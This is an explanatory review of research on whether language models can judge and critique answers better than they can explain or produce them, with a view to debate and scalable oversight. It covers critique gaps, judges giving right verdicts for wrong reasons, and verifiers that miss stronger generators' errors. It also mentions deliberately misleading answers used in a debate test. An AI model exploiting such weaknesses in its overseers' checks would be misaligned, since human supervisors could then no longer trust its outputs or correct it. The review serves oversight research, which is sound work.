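| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Put a list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE: answer multiple-choice questions about a text | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

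Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps come from the outside check on critiques, which lets a model try doubtful criticisms without penalty. On RACE, for example, the models were nearly perfect at naming a wrong answer when there was one, but found it harder to judge whether there was one, and the checking program made that judgment for them.

The critique gap on summaries stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE. OpenAI concluded in its account of the study that the models know about some problems that "they can't or don't articulate".

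### Do the verdicts reflect unstated knowledge?

A single critique might understate what a model is able to explain, so Saunders and colleagues also tried showing a person eight critiques of each answer, or only the one the model picked as the best of eight. Both did better than a single critique, and showing all eight did better than showing the model's pick, but neither matched the model's direct verdicts. Unlucky sampling therefore doesn't explain the gap, though better prompting, or letting the model reason at length before it criticises, might still have closed it.

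Other results also suggest that the critiques were of limited use. Using critiques to select the best answer worked better with four answers than with two, but possibly worse with eight, though the data were noisy. The large models could improve their own summaries by revising them, but revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first selected a good critique from several. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the highest-rated one may have worked even better.

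Another explanation is that the verdicts rest partly on cues other than flaws. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a labeller's writing style and has learned that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. The model can correctly predict that a summary has a flaw without having found one, so it has no flaw to describe. This would produce a positive critique gap even if the model had no unstated knowledge of flaws. But the gap was also positive on 3-SAT, where there is no labeller's style to recognise.

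The measurements on summaries also depend on labellers who often disagree. Two labellers agreed on which of two critiques was better about 75% of the time, and they agreed no more often when comparing answers. If they all overlook the same kind of flaw, the scores for answering, judging and criticising will be wrong. Saunders and colleagues add that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one. The artificial tasks don't have this problem, so their mixed results are harder to dismiss.

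An appendix to the study tests a minimal form of debate, in which one side answers, the other makes a single criticism, and the answer counts as good only if the criticism isn't helpful. The researchers measured how often the largest model could pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. The model judged the summaries either directly or by writing several critiques of each and using its rating of the most helpful critique as the verdict. The second method improved with more critiques, but it never matched direct judgement and seemed to be levelling off below it.

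This result is evidence against the simplest version of debate for those models and that task. Saunders and colleagues point out that the helpfulness rating may have favored nitpicks over serious flaws. They also argue that debate should help most where human labels are systematically biased, and that the errors in their labels may instead have come from occasional carelessness. Nobody replied to the critiques, so the experiment tested only the first exchange of a debate.

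McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using larger models and computer code. People inserted bugs into programs. The researchers trained some models to judge whether someone had tampered with a program, and others to write critiques of it. In the tenth of cases where the largest judging model was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

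This weakens the idea that a model's verdict sets an upper limit on what it can state. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a model to give verdicts was not enough to extract its knowledge, and they left the critique gap to future work. However, their critic models had the advantage of being able to list several problems in one program, and longer lists caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms. Some of the 54% may be real bugs listed among imaginary ones, and a person would have to separate them.

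### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Later research has mostly tested something easier than the 2022 study did, which is whether a model's stated reason is right when its verdict is right. Even this is tested less often than it could be. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with expert-marked errors, notes that oversight research has largely tested whether judges reach correct yes-or-no verdicts and has paid far less attention to whether they find the real problem. Zhang (2023), in *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap*, applied the idea of the critique gap to human values. Outside mathematical proofs, much of the newer evidence comes from software security.

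*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on code with 114 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each program. The models had to say whether the code was vulnerable and name the cause. GPT-5 compared that cause with one that experts had verified, and its comparisons matched human judgement about 95% of the time. The models gave a wrong cause in 30.3% of their correct verdicts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to a harmless line and described the faulty line as "good practice".

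Many of the wrong reasons probably accompany lucky guesses, so the 30.3% doesn't measure how often models detect flaws they can't state. Half of the programs were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% correct verdicts, and the ten models together got 52.5% (2,394 of 4,560). A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will be right about most of the vulnerable programs, but it will have to make up a reason whenever it hasn't found the real flaw. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, flagged over 80% of the vulnerable programs but named the right cause in fewer than 10%. Best-of-2 handles luck better, because a model that guesses gains nothing over the generator.

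*DREA* (2026) finds that models' reasoning was flawed in 26–55% of the cases where they correctly flagged a vulnerable program. It also compares models that see a single function with models that can explore all of a project's code. When DeepSeek-V3.2 could explore all the code, it found more vulnerabilities, but its reasoning was sound in 45% of its correct detections, compared with 74% when it saw a single function. The paper attributes this drop to the extra detections, which tended to be harder cases. If so, models give their worst explanations for the flaws they can barely detect, which are the flaws a human supervisor most needs explained.

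Not all the evidence from code points this way. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), researchers scored explanations by hand and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 full marks 93.6% of the time. Two GPT models that were worse at detecting vulnerabilities also made more mistakes in explaining them, and the paper concludes that how well a model explains vulnerabilities largely reflects how well it detects them. The studies used different models, code and scoring rules, any of which could account for the disagreement.

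In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on more general questions. They planted one error in an otherwise good answer and asked each model to choose between the flawed answer and a sound one. On hard items, when a model chose correctly, its explanation identified the error 44% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are very uncertain: the range for the lowest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is 11% to 78%. Li and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory. The model that graded the explanations also rejected some valid ones, so the true figures may be higher.

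By a rough calculation, lucky guesses could account for most of the correct choices that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made without identifying the error. It chose correctly on 89.7% of the hard items, and it both chose correctly and identified the error on 76.9%. If it detected the error in 79.4% of the items and guessed on the other 20.6%, it would get half of those guesses right and score 89.7%. On these assumptions, it explained nearly every error it detected. GPT-4o-mini gave a good explanation for 75% of its correct choices, but it chose correctly so rarely that only 20% of the items had both a correct choice and a good explanation.

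Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons for preferring one response to another with experts' reasons. They split the experts' explanations into separate points, then gave 19 models the same pairs of responses and asked them to choose the better response in each pair and list five reasons. On average, even the best models' lists covered only about 40% of the experts' points.

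In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose the response that the experts preferred. o3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the winner's emoji and its heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't check the length. Across the whole test, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's score for its reasons was almost 50% lower than o3's.

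Most of the models' reasons could have been right despite the 40% figure, because a model gets no credit for a sound reason that the experts didn't mention, and five reasons can't cover every point when the experts made seven. Comparing o3 with o3-mini is more informative because both were scored under the same rules. The comparison shows that two judges with similar records can differ greatly in how much they give a person to check.

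Models can also struggle to explain flaws when they don't have to give a verdict. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) asked models to describe what had gone wrong in individual pieces of generated text, and the strongest were right 62–67% of the time. Some of the explanations counted as wrong were valid but differed from the human annotator's.

Models show the opposite failure on medical notes. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected. Models often reported an error in both notes. In 38% of these cases, on average, the model flagged the faulty sentence in the first note and its corrected counterpart in the second. It located the right sentence but didn't distinguish the error from its correction, so its verdicts on those pairs are worthless on their own. Such a model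 might still be useful if a clinician checked the sentences it flagged, much as the models in 2022 benefited from an outside check on RACE.

### Training judges to give reasons

Models judge better than they explain partly because of what developers reward. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the response that experts preferred, but not for the reasons they gave. The share of the experts' points that one model covered fell from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The reasons also became less useful for checking, as the share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Careful checking did little to raise the reward, so the model came to rely on easier cues that led to the same choice.

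They then rewarded a model only when its choice was right, and gave a larger reward the better its reasons matched the experts'. Coverage rose to 37% on the main test, but only to 25% on creative writing. Verdicts also improved, and the larger of two models scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. *R-Align* (2026) proposes a similar rule, which rewards a judge only if its verdict is right and a second model approves its reasoning.

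These results suggest that the critique gap depends on training as well as ability, and that a judge trained only to pick winners may become harder to check as it gets better at picking them. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts no longer matched its stated reasons.

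## How large are the gaps on tasks with known answers?

A model that can't explain a flaw may still pick the better of two answers, and researchers can use an answer key to measure how often it does. Davidson and colleagues divide generator-verifier gaps into three kinds. A factual gap arises when someone can recognise a fact but can't recall it, such as a name they can pick from a list but can't remember unprompted. A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with sudoku. An aesthetic gap arises when someone can recognise good work but can't match it. Researchers can score factual and computational tasks against a key, without relying on opinions of quality.

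### Mathematics, trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues, whose definition of the gap appears above, measured it in seven families of models: three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because that training can blur the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. Besides the multiple-choice and written-out formats, the researchers tried a tournament, in which the model compared answers in pairs and the winners advanced.

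On 1,320 grade-school maths problems, written-out marks out of ten improved the answers of most Qwen-1.5 models by about two percentage points.

| Qwen-1.5 model size (parameters) | Answers correct | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | 0.00 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 0.03 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 0.06 |
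| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 0.08 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 0.08 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 0.15 |

The other families gave similar results. Written-out judging did not add much more than four points for any of the 21 models with results on these problems. Gains and losses were larger in the other formats, ranging from −6.6 to +7.7 points for multiple choice and from −1.0 to +7.8 for the tournament. Whether the smallest models can improve their own answers depends on the format and threshold, although Song and colleagues conclude that they cannot. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3.8 points with one multiple-choice threshold and lost 6.6 with another.

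Checks in different formats also catch different errors. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, multiple choice added 4.7 points, written-out verdicts 2.4 and written-out marks 2.0. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks added 5.5 points. A gap measured with one format and one check per answer may therefore understate what the model can detect.

The relative gap rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Song and colleagues suggest that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the gap, although that amount differs between model families. The table shows a small dip at 7 billion parameters, though they describe the rise as steady. Part of the rise would occur even if verification never improved, as in the worked example above. The absolute gap showed no clear trend with computation.

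The trend was also less reliable in models with further training. It disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and the instruction-trained versions of Qwen-2.5. It held in the chat versions of Llama-2, but there were only three of those.

The gap was almost zero on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model correctly answered 41% of 3,610 questions that people had typed into a search engine, and filtering its answers raised that by 0.3 points. No model in any family gained a full point, and several lost one or two. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a name or date has no steps to retrace, as a maths solution does, so a model that never learned the fact has no separate way to check it.

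Most models gained nothing from filtering their answers to Sudoku puzzles, which should be the ideal case for checking. The researchers used 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with one solution, and let the models reason in writing both when solving and when checking. Among the exceptions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model rose from 1.7% to 7.2%, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model from 2.0% to 3.3%. The largest Qwen-2 model rose from 8.8% to about 26%, and its instruction-trained version gained 23 percentage points from a similar start.

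Even if a task's answers are easy to check in the complexity-theory sense, a generator-verifier gap is not guaranteed. Checking even a four-by-four sudoku grid requires a model to keep track of rows, columns and boxes without making a mistake. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models can check school maths because their training data contained many examples of people doing so, but few of people checking sudoku. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

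### How quickly training uses up the gap

If a model can pick out its better answers, developers can train it on those answers and repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this on grade-school maths with four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, which judged answers with written-out yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave multiple-choice verdicts instead, the gap was nearly gone after one round. On a harder set of maths problems, the gap with written-out verdicts lasted about four rounds.

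Accuracy rose over the rounds, but some of the increase came from learning to state the final answer in the format the test required, rather than from checking. As a result, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models' accuracy after one round exceeded their original accuracy plus the gap.

A model can still make mistakes when its gap is zero. As training went on, a single answer became more likely to be correct, but a large batch of answers became less likely to contain a correct one. The model was settling on one answer to each question, and some of those answers were wrong. The variety of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers no longer declined when the researchers replaced its verdicts with the answer key, but it still declined when they used the 72-billion-parameter model's verdicts instead. This fits the explanation that training removes the errors a verifier detects and reinforces the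 ones it accepts.

### Choosing from a list of answers

Earlier in 2024, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They showed models several of their own answers to a question, asked them to choose the best, and compared that choice with an answer picked at random from the same list. They tested 14 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, on grade-school maths, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and general instructions, for which GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten.

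On average, choosing made almost no difference. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on maths and 1.0 on trivia, raised it by 0.1 on the misconception questions, and lowered the marks out of ten for following instructions by 0.06. Only two of more than fifty comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Both were on trivia, where Llama-2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. Giving the weaker chat models more worked examples of choosing, or examples with written reasons, did not reliably help.

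One very poor result accounts for the trivia average. The smallest Llama-2 base model fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose its own answer, while the other 13 models gained 0.2 points on average. This agrees with the trivia results of Song and colleagues.

The maths results are harder to reconcile. Both studies tested the same five base models on almost the same problems, and all five did better when they marked each answer separately than when they chose from a list.

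| Base model | Gain on maths from marking each answer | Gain on maths from choosing from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | +0.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama-2 13B | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | +2.1 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | +2.6 | +1.1 |

Jiang and colleagues found little difference between having models compare several answers at once and having them score each answer separately, so the difficulty of comparing answers may not explain why the two papers' results differ. Other details may matter more. Song and colleagues sampled many more answers and reported the thresholds that worked best. Jiang and colleagues gave a model the score of its worst answer whenever its choice was unreadable, though this usually happened less than 5% of the time.

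Their statistical test also assumed by default that choosing brings no benefit, and the set of maths questions was too small to rule out a modest one. Judging from the uncertainty they report, Llama-2 70B's gain on maths would have needed to be about three points to be statistically significant. A true gain of two points, typical of the other study's results, would usually have gone undetected. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Neither found that models in general are much better at judging their own maths answers than at producing them.

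The strongest models did slightly better. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 gained on nearly every task, by at most 2.1 points. Two older models, trained to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predict the next word, gained four to six points on trivia and on the misconception questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word training favours producing answers over judging them, but warn that these models also differed in their training data.

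### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues argue that factual gaps do exist, but only at certain stages of learning, whereas the trivia results suggest that they hardly exist. Nobody can tell how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so the researchers made up 150 facts and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten differently worded sentences stating each fact. One of the facts is that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers then asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether Hoibalbali cures a real disease such as malaria. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

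All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. At one stage, they verified facts well above chance but could recall almost none. With more training, recall caught up in every model except Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest, where some of the gap remained. Developers could not have seen this from the usual measure of training progress, which improved smoothly throughout.

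Davidson and colleagues suggest that verification comes before recall because verifying requires choosing between two verdicts, while recall requires producing the whole name piece by piece.

The gap reopened when the models were then trained on roughly 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above recall. Verification held up better in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts.

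The researchers then trained the models on the same sentences with a new answer in place of the old. When asked to produce an answer, the models gave the new one. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new, because the training sentences didn't state that the old one was now false. News reports of a new fact also seldom state that the previous one no longer holds.

### What the frontier models show

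To see whether commercial models behave the same way, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families on three kinds of real fact from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which receive wide coverage; basketball scores, which receive less; and winning lottery numbers, which receive very little. The altered answers were close to the truth, with index values changed by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points.

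The results followed the same stages as the experiment with invented facts. Models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify but not produce somewhat better-known facts, and they did both well on the best-known ones. Recent events reached this last stage sooner than older ones, share prices reached it sooner than basketball scores, and lottery numbers never reached it.

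For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Guessing explains part of the difference, because a model that recognised only the scores it could produce, and guessed about the rest, would get 50% + 25% = 75%. GPT-5.4 did nine points better than that, which suggests that it recognised some scores it couldn't recall.

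However, this surplus disappears when averaged over all three kinds of fact. Davidson and colleagues report a gap of 28 points for GPT-5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these figures are just the balanced accuracy of the verdicts minus the share of facts produced. The last column below shows the expected balanced accuracy of a model that recognises exactly the facts it can produce and guesses about the rest.

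| Model | Facts produced correctly | Balanced accuracy of verdicts | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

For five of the six models, guessing predicts the verdicts to within two points, and the sixth did worse than guessing. So if there is a gap on some facts, unusually poor verdicts on others must offset it. Guessing can also explain why the reported gap is wider in smaller models, since they know fewer facts and must guess more often. The experiment with invented facts is stronger evidence for a factual gap, because the models verified those facts well but produced almost none of them.

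More reasoning effort did not help GPT-5.4 recall more. It mostly made the model more likely to accept a statement, whether correct or altered. The share of correct facts it accepted rose from 82% to 90%, but the share of altered facts it rejected fell from 64% to 61%.

The confusion between old and new facts also appeared in these models. The researchers asked them whether a song held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. Models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that place in an adjacent week than at rejecting other songs from the top ten.

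### Why the trivia results differ

Davidson and colleagues suggest that trivia shows no gap because ordinary test questions concern well-known facts, which models can already recall as well as they can recognise them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The explanation would hold only if the model also failed to recognise most of the facts it missed.

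A difference in which answers the model judged probably matters more. Davidson and colleagues had the model judge the correct answer, while Song and colleagues had it judge only answers it had written itself. A fact that a model recognises but can't recall will seldom appear among its own answers, so the verifier can seldom choose it. The same model could therefore show a large gap in one test and none in the other. The published trivia results also come from multiple-choice verdicts without reasoning, whereas the models that learned invented facts reasoned before answering.

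Which test is closer to debate depends on where the true answer comes from. A model working alone has to produce the true answer before it can choose it, but in a debate the other side may state it, and then recognising it is enough.

### Checks that models can make but do not use

In all these experiments, the model was asked for a verdict. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to a proposed answer when nobody asks them to judge it. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families three tasks based on the same problems. The model had to solve the problem alone, judge a proposed answer, or solve the problem after receiving a proposed answer from a user or a software tool. In the third task, they recorded whether the model's final answer was the one it had received.

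The problems included 3-SAT formulas, the logic puzzles from the 2022 critique experiments, which can be very hard to solve but are easy to check clause by clause. Yet each of the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid answers it received. Most formulas had several valid solutions, so a model that detected an invalid answer could have given a valid one instead, but the models almost never did.

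Many of the same models rejected those answers when asked to judge them. When they could work through the clauses, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid answers, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B adopted all 2,287 invalid answers as a solver but rejected all of them as a judge.

These rejection rates are less conclusive than they look, because the judges that could write out their reasoning saw only invalid answers. A model that called everything invalid would have earned a perfect score. The test that required one-word replies also included valid answers, and ten of the twelve models did no better than chance on it. But in a further test that asked about single clauses, eleven models had a balanced accuracy between 67% and 100%. Most could therefore do at least part of the check, even if the rejection rates overstate how well they would judge a mixture of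 valid and invalid answers.

The study shows that a model may be able to check an answer and still repeat it without checking it. It does not measure a generator-verifier gap, because nobody used the model's verdicts to select answers.

Results on a separate set of physics and molecular biology problems suggest that one reason is how little working models do before answering. They could write thousands of words of working, but ten of the twelve typically wrote a few dozen at most. Gemma-4-31B, which typically wrote more, adopted 93% of the wrong answers on electrical circuits and gene sequences when it had to reply briefly. When it could work first, it adopted 45% in the third of cases where it wrote the least working and 21% in the third where it wrote the most. When checking an answer took especially little work, as in comparing two strands of DNA letter by letter, models also relied less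 on answers they had rejected.

A verifier's score when it is asked for verdicts is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a claim it hasn't been asked to check. Instructing a debate judge to check each claim, and giving it room to do so, may matter as much as its ability to check them.

### What determines the size of a gap

When models filter their own answers to questions with known answers, they usually gain between zero and four points on school maths and less than one point on trivia. The 17-point gain on sudoku is an exception, and it depended partly on how much room the generator had to improve.

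The largest Qwen-2 model's gains depended heavily on how much room it had to improve. With written-out verdicts, it gained only 2.5 points on school maths, where it was already right 82% of the time, and 17 points on sudoku, where it was right 9% of the time. But its relative gaps were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.21, meaning that filtering removed about a fifth of the possible error on each task. The verifier was still more informative on sudoku, because removing a fifth of the error is harder when few of the answers to choose from are correct.

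Gaps also depend on how plausible the wrong answers are. Jiang and colleagues made their test easier by replacing wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, and by multiplying or dividing wrong maths answers by 100. Every model they tried then chose better on maths, and on trivia choosing was far more accurate than random selection. The models could reject absurd answers but had trouble rejecting the kinds of mistakes they actually make.

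This especially hurts self-verification, because a model finds its own mistakes more plausible than other wrong answers. In the arithmetic tests of Kawada and Kellis, Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone else proposed it, but adopted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. All nine models tested showed the same preference, although it was much weaker in some. On most of the problems where the researchers could compare the two, the model had rated its usual mistake as more likely than the correct answer before it saw any proposal.

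A different verifier may not share those mistakes, but the gap also depends on how capable the verifier is. Song and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the other model held fixed, the gap grew as the verifier became larger and shrank as the generator became larger. When a small model checked a much larger one, there was sometimes no gap.

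## Do the gaps last as models grow stronger?

A generator-verifier gap depends on both the generator and the verifier, so "models are growing stronger" can mean three things. One model may play both roles, and its successor may be better at both. The verifier may improve while the generator stays the same, as when a new model checks an old model's answers. Or the generator may improve while the verifier stays the same.

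In debate, the debaters usually improve together, so an opponent's skill at finding flaws may keep pace with the other side's skill at avoiding them. A human judge does not improve as the debaters do, and a small judge model falls further behind unless someone replaces it. For a judge weaker than the debaters, the most important question is therefore what happens to the gap when only the generator improves.

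### When only the generator improves

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered questions from 12 benchmarks and judged one another's answers. The questions were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions on academic knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and did not see the correct answer.

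Verifiers missed a larger share of the errors made by stronger generators. The true negative rate mentioned earlier fell from 68% to 17% when Qwen2.5-72B checked maths answers by Qwen3-32B instead of Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all the verifiers followed the same pattern in all three subject areas. Their true positive rates were mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. Verifiers therefore accepted most of what a strong generator wrote, whether it was right or wrong. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by about 3.1 for the weaker generator (1 / 0.32) and by only 1.2 for the stronger one (1 / 0.83).

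The reason seems to be that weak generators make errors a reader can spot without knowing the answer. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that an even sum was certain. The verifier caught the contradiction. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine almost 99,000 wrong answers, and it found fewer contradictions, arithmetic slips and unfinished solutions as the generators got stronger.

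Some of the fall could come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, a strong generator is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer, and a verifier that accepts it is counted as missing an error. Zhou and colleagues rechecked answers with several programs and models, but these checks compared each answer with the key, so they could not reveal mistakes in the key.

The pattern also held for Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the other open models, and for different verifier instructions, including one to solve the problem first. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging also caught fewer errors as the generator improved, although their true negative rates fell less.

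Training a model specifically to judge doesn't remove the problem either. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests three models trained to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same generator. The training pairs came from older generators that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems on a single attempt. Every judge did worse on pairs from newer generators, which solved 42–50%. Retraining on the newer generators' answers consistently helped, and judges trained that way still did fairly well on the older generators' answers.

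That remedy can work for mathematics, where an answer key shows which of the two answers is correct. It helps much less with questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, which are the ones debate is meant for.

### When only the verifier improves

Better solvers are generally better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues found that, across all the problems, a model's balanced accuracy as a verifier rose almost linearly with the share of problems it could solve. The relationship was different when they separated the problems by difficulty. The approximate figures below are their examples from mathematics.

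| Problems | Share the two verifiers could solve | Balanced accuracy as verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% and 60% | About 70% for both |
| Medium | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| Easy | Nearly 100% for both | About 10 points apart |

On hard problems, better solvers were little better at judging solutions. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, though in this example a 30-point difference in solving ability came with a difference of only five points in balanced accuracy. On easy problems, some models that could solve almost everything were still noticeably worse than others at spotting mistakes in solutions they hadn't written.

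As problems got harder, verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers (the true positive rate), but the share of wrong answers they rejected (the true negative rate) showed no consistent trend. The exceptions were the two models that reasoned at length, which also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers on harder problems.

Verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, so their own mistakes can lead them to reject correct answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small Qwen model correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the verifier, worked out 1/5 and rejected the answer. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of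 its explanations contained a mistake of this kind.

On some hard multiple-choice questions, this habit made verifiers less accurate than chance. A verifier that picks the wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own.

Checking by solving the problem again is no easier than producing an answer, so it gives the verifier no natural advantage. It also fails on questions the judge can't answer, which are the ones where a weak judge needs help. A judge who can follow an argument step by step may still do well, but these experiments show that models often don't check that way when they can choose their own method.

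A better verifier also matters less when the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter other models' answers. As the generator improved, the two verifiers' results converged because both missed more errors. Neither raised a strong generator's accuracy by more than about ten points at any level of difficulty. On the language-reasoning questions, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected slightly more than GPT-4o.

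### When one model plays both roles

The second large study, by Lu and colleagues, covered nine benchmarks, ranging from sudoku and school maths to graduate-level science, and 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, and 21 had received further training.

Self-verification added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had received reasoning training. Checking answers from other models in the same family added a little more, and checking answers from other families added the most. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, older models that do not routinely reason at length, gained more from checking their own answers. Across the 21 models with further training, better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

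Song and colleagues found that the relative gap rises with pretraining compute, which seems to contradict this result. But they studied older base models and divided each gain by the room left for improvement, whereas Lu and colleagues report the gain itself. A stronger generator leaves less room to improve, so the gain can shrink while the relative gap grows, as in the worked example above.

Lu and colleagues also found that false acceptances rose, which the shrinking room for improvement can't explain. They compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions that had received further training. The training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-verification, but it made them better at checking answers from other model families.

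Models may be biased towards their own work, but this comparison can't establish that, because it changes both whose work is checked and how strong the generator is. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is also strong, and its errors are hard to see. When it checks other families, the reported figure averages over all their models, including many much weaker ones. A strong verifier would therefore look better at checking other families even if it had no bias. To isolate bias, researchers would have to compare how well it detects its own errors with how well it detects those of equally strong generators from other families.

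### Has checking stopped being easier, or does it happen earlier?

A near-zero gap in a reasoning model has at least two possible explanations. Checking an answer may no longer be easier for the model than producing one, or the model may already check its work while producing the answer, leaving little for a separate check to correct.

Lu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which checked their work unprompted, also gained least from being told to check it.

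A word search can't show whether the checking helped, since a model may write "wait" and then repeat its mistake. In the same study, further training reduced Qwen2.5's gain from self-verification, even though the resulting models almost never used these phrases. Something else must have reduced the gain in that family, such as there being fewer or subtler errors left to find.

Studies that follow individual solutions show more clearly what the checks achieve. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They found where each solution first reached an answer, then looked at what the model did next. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of what the models wrote and raised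 accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

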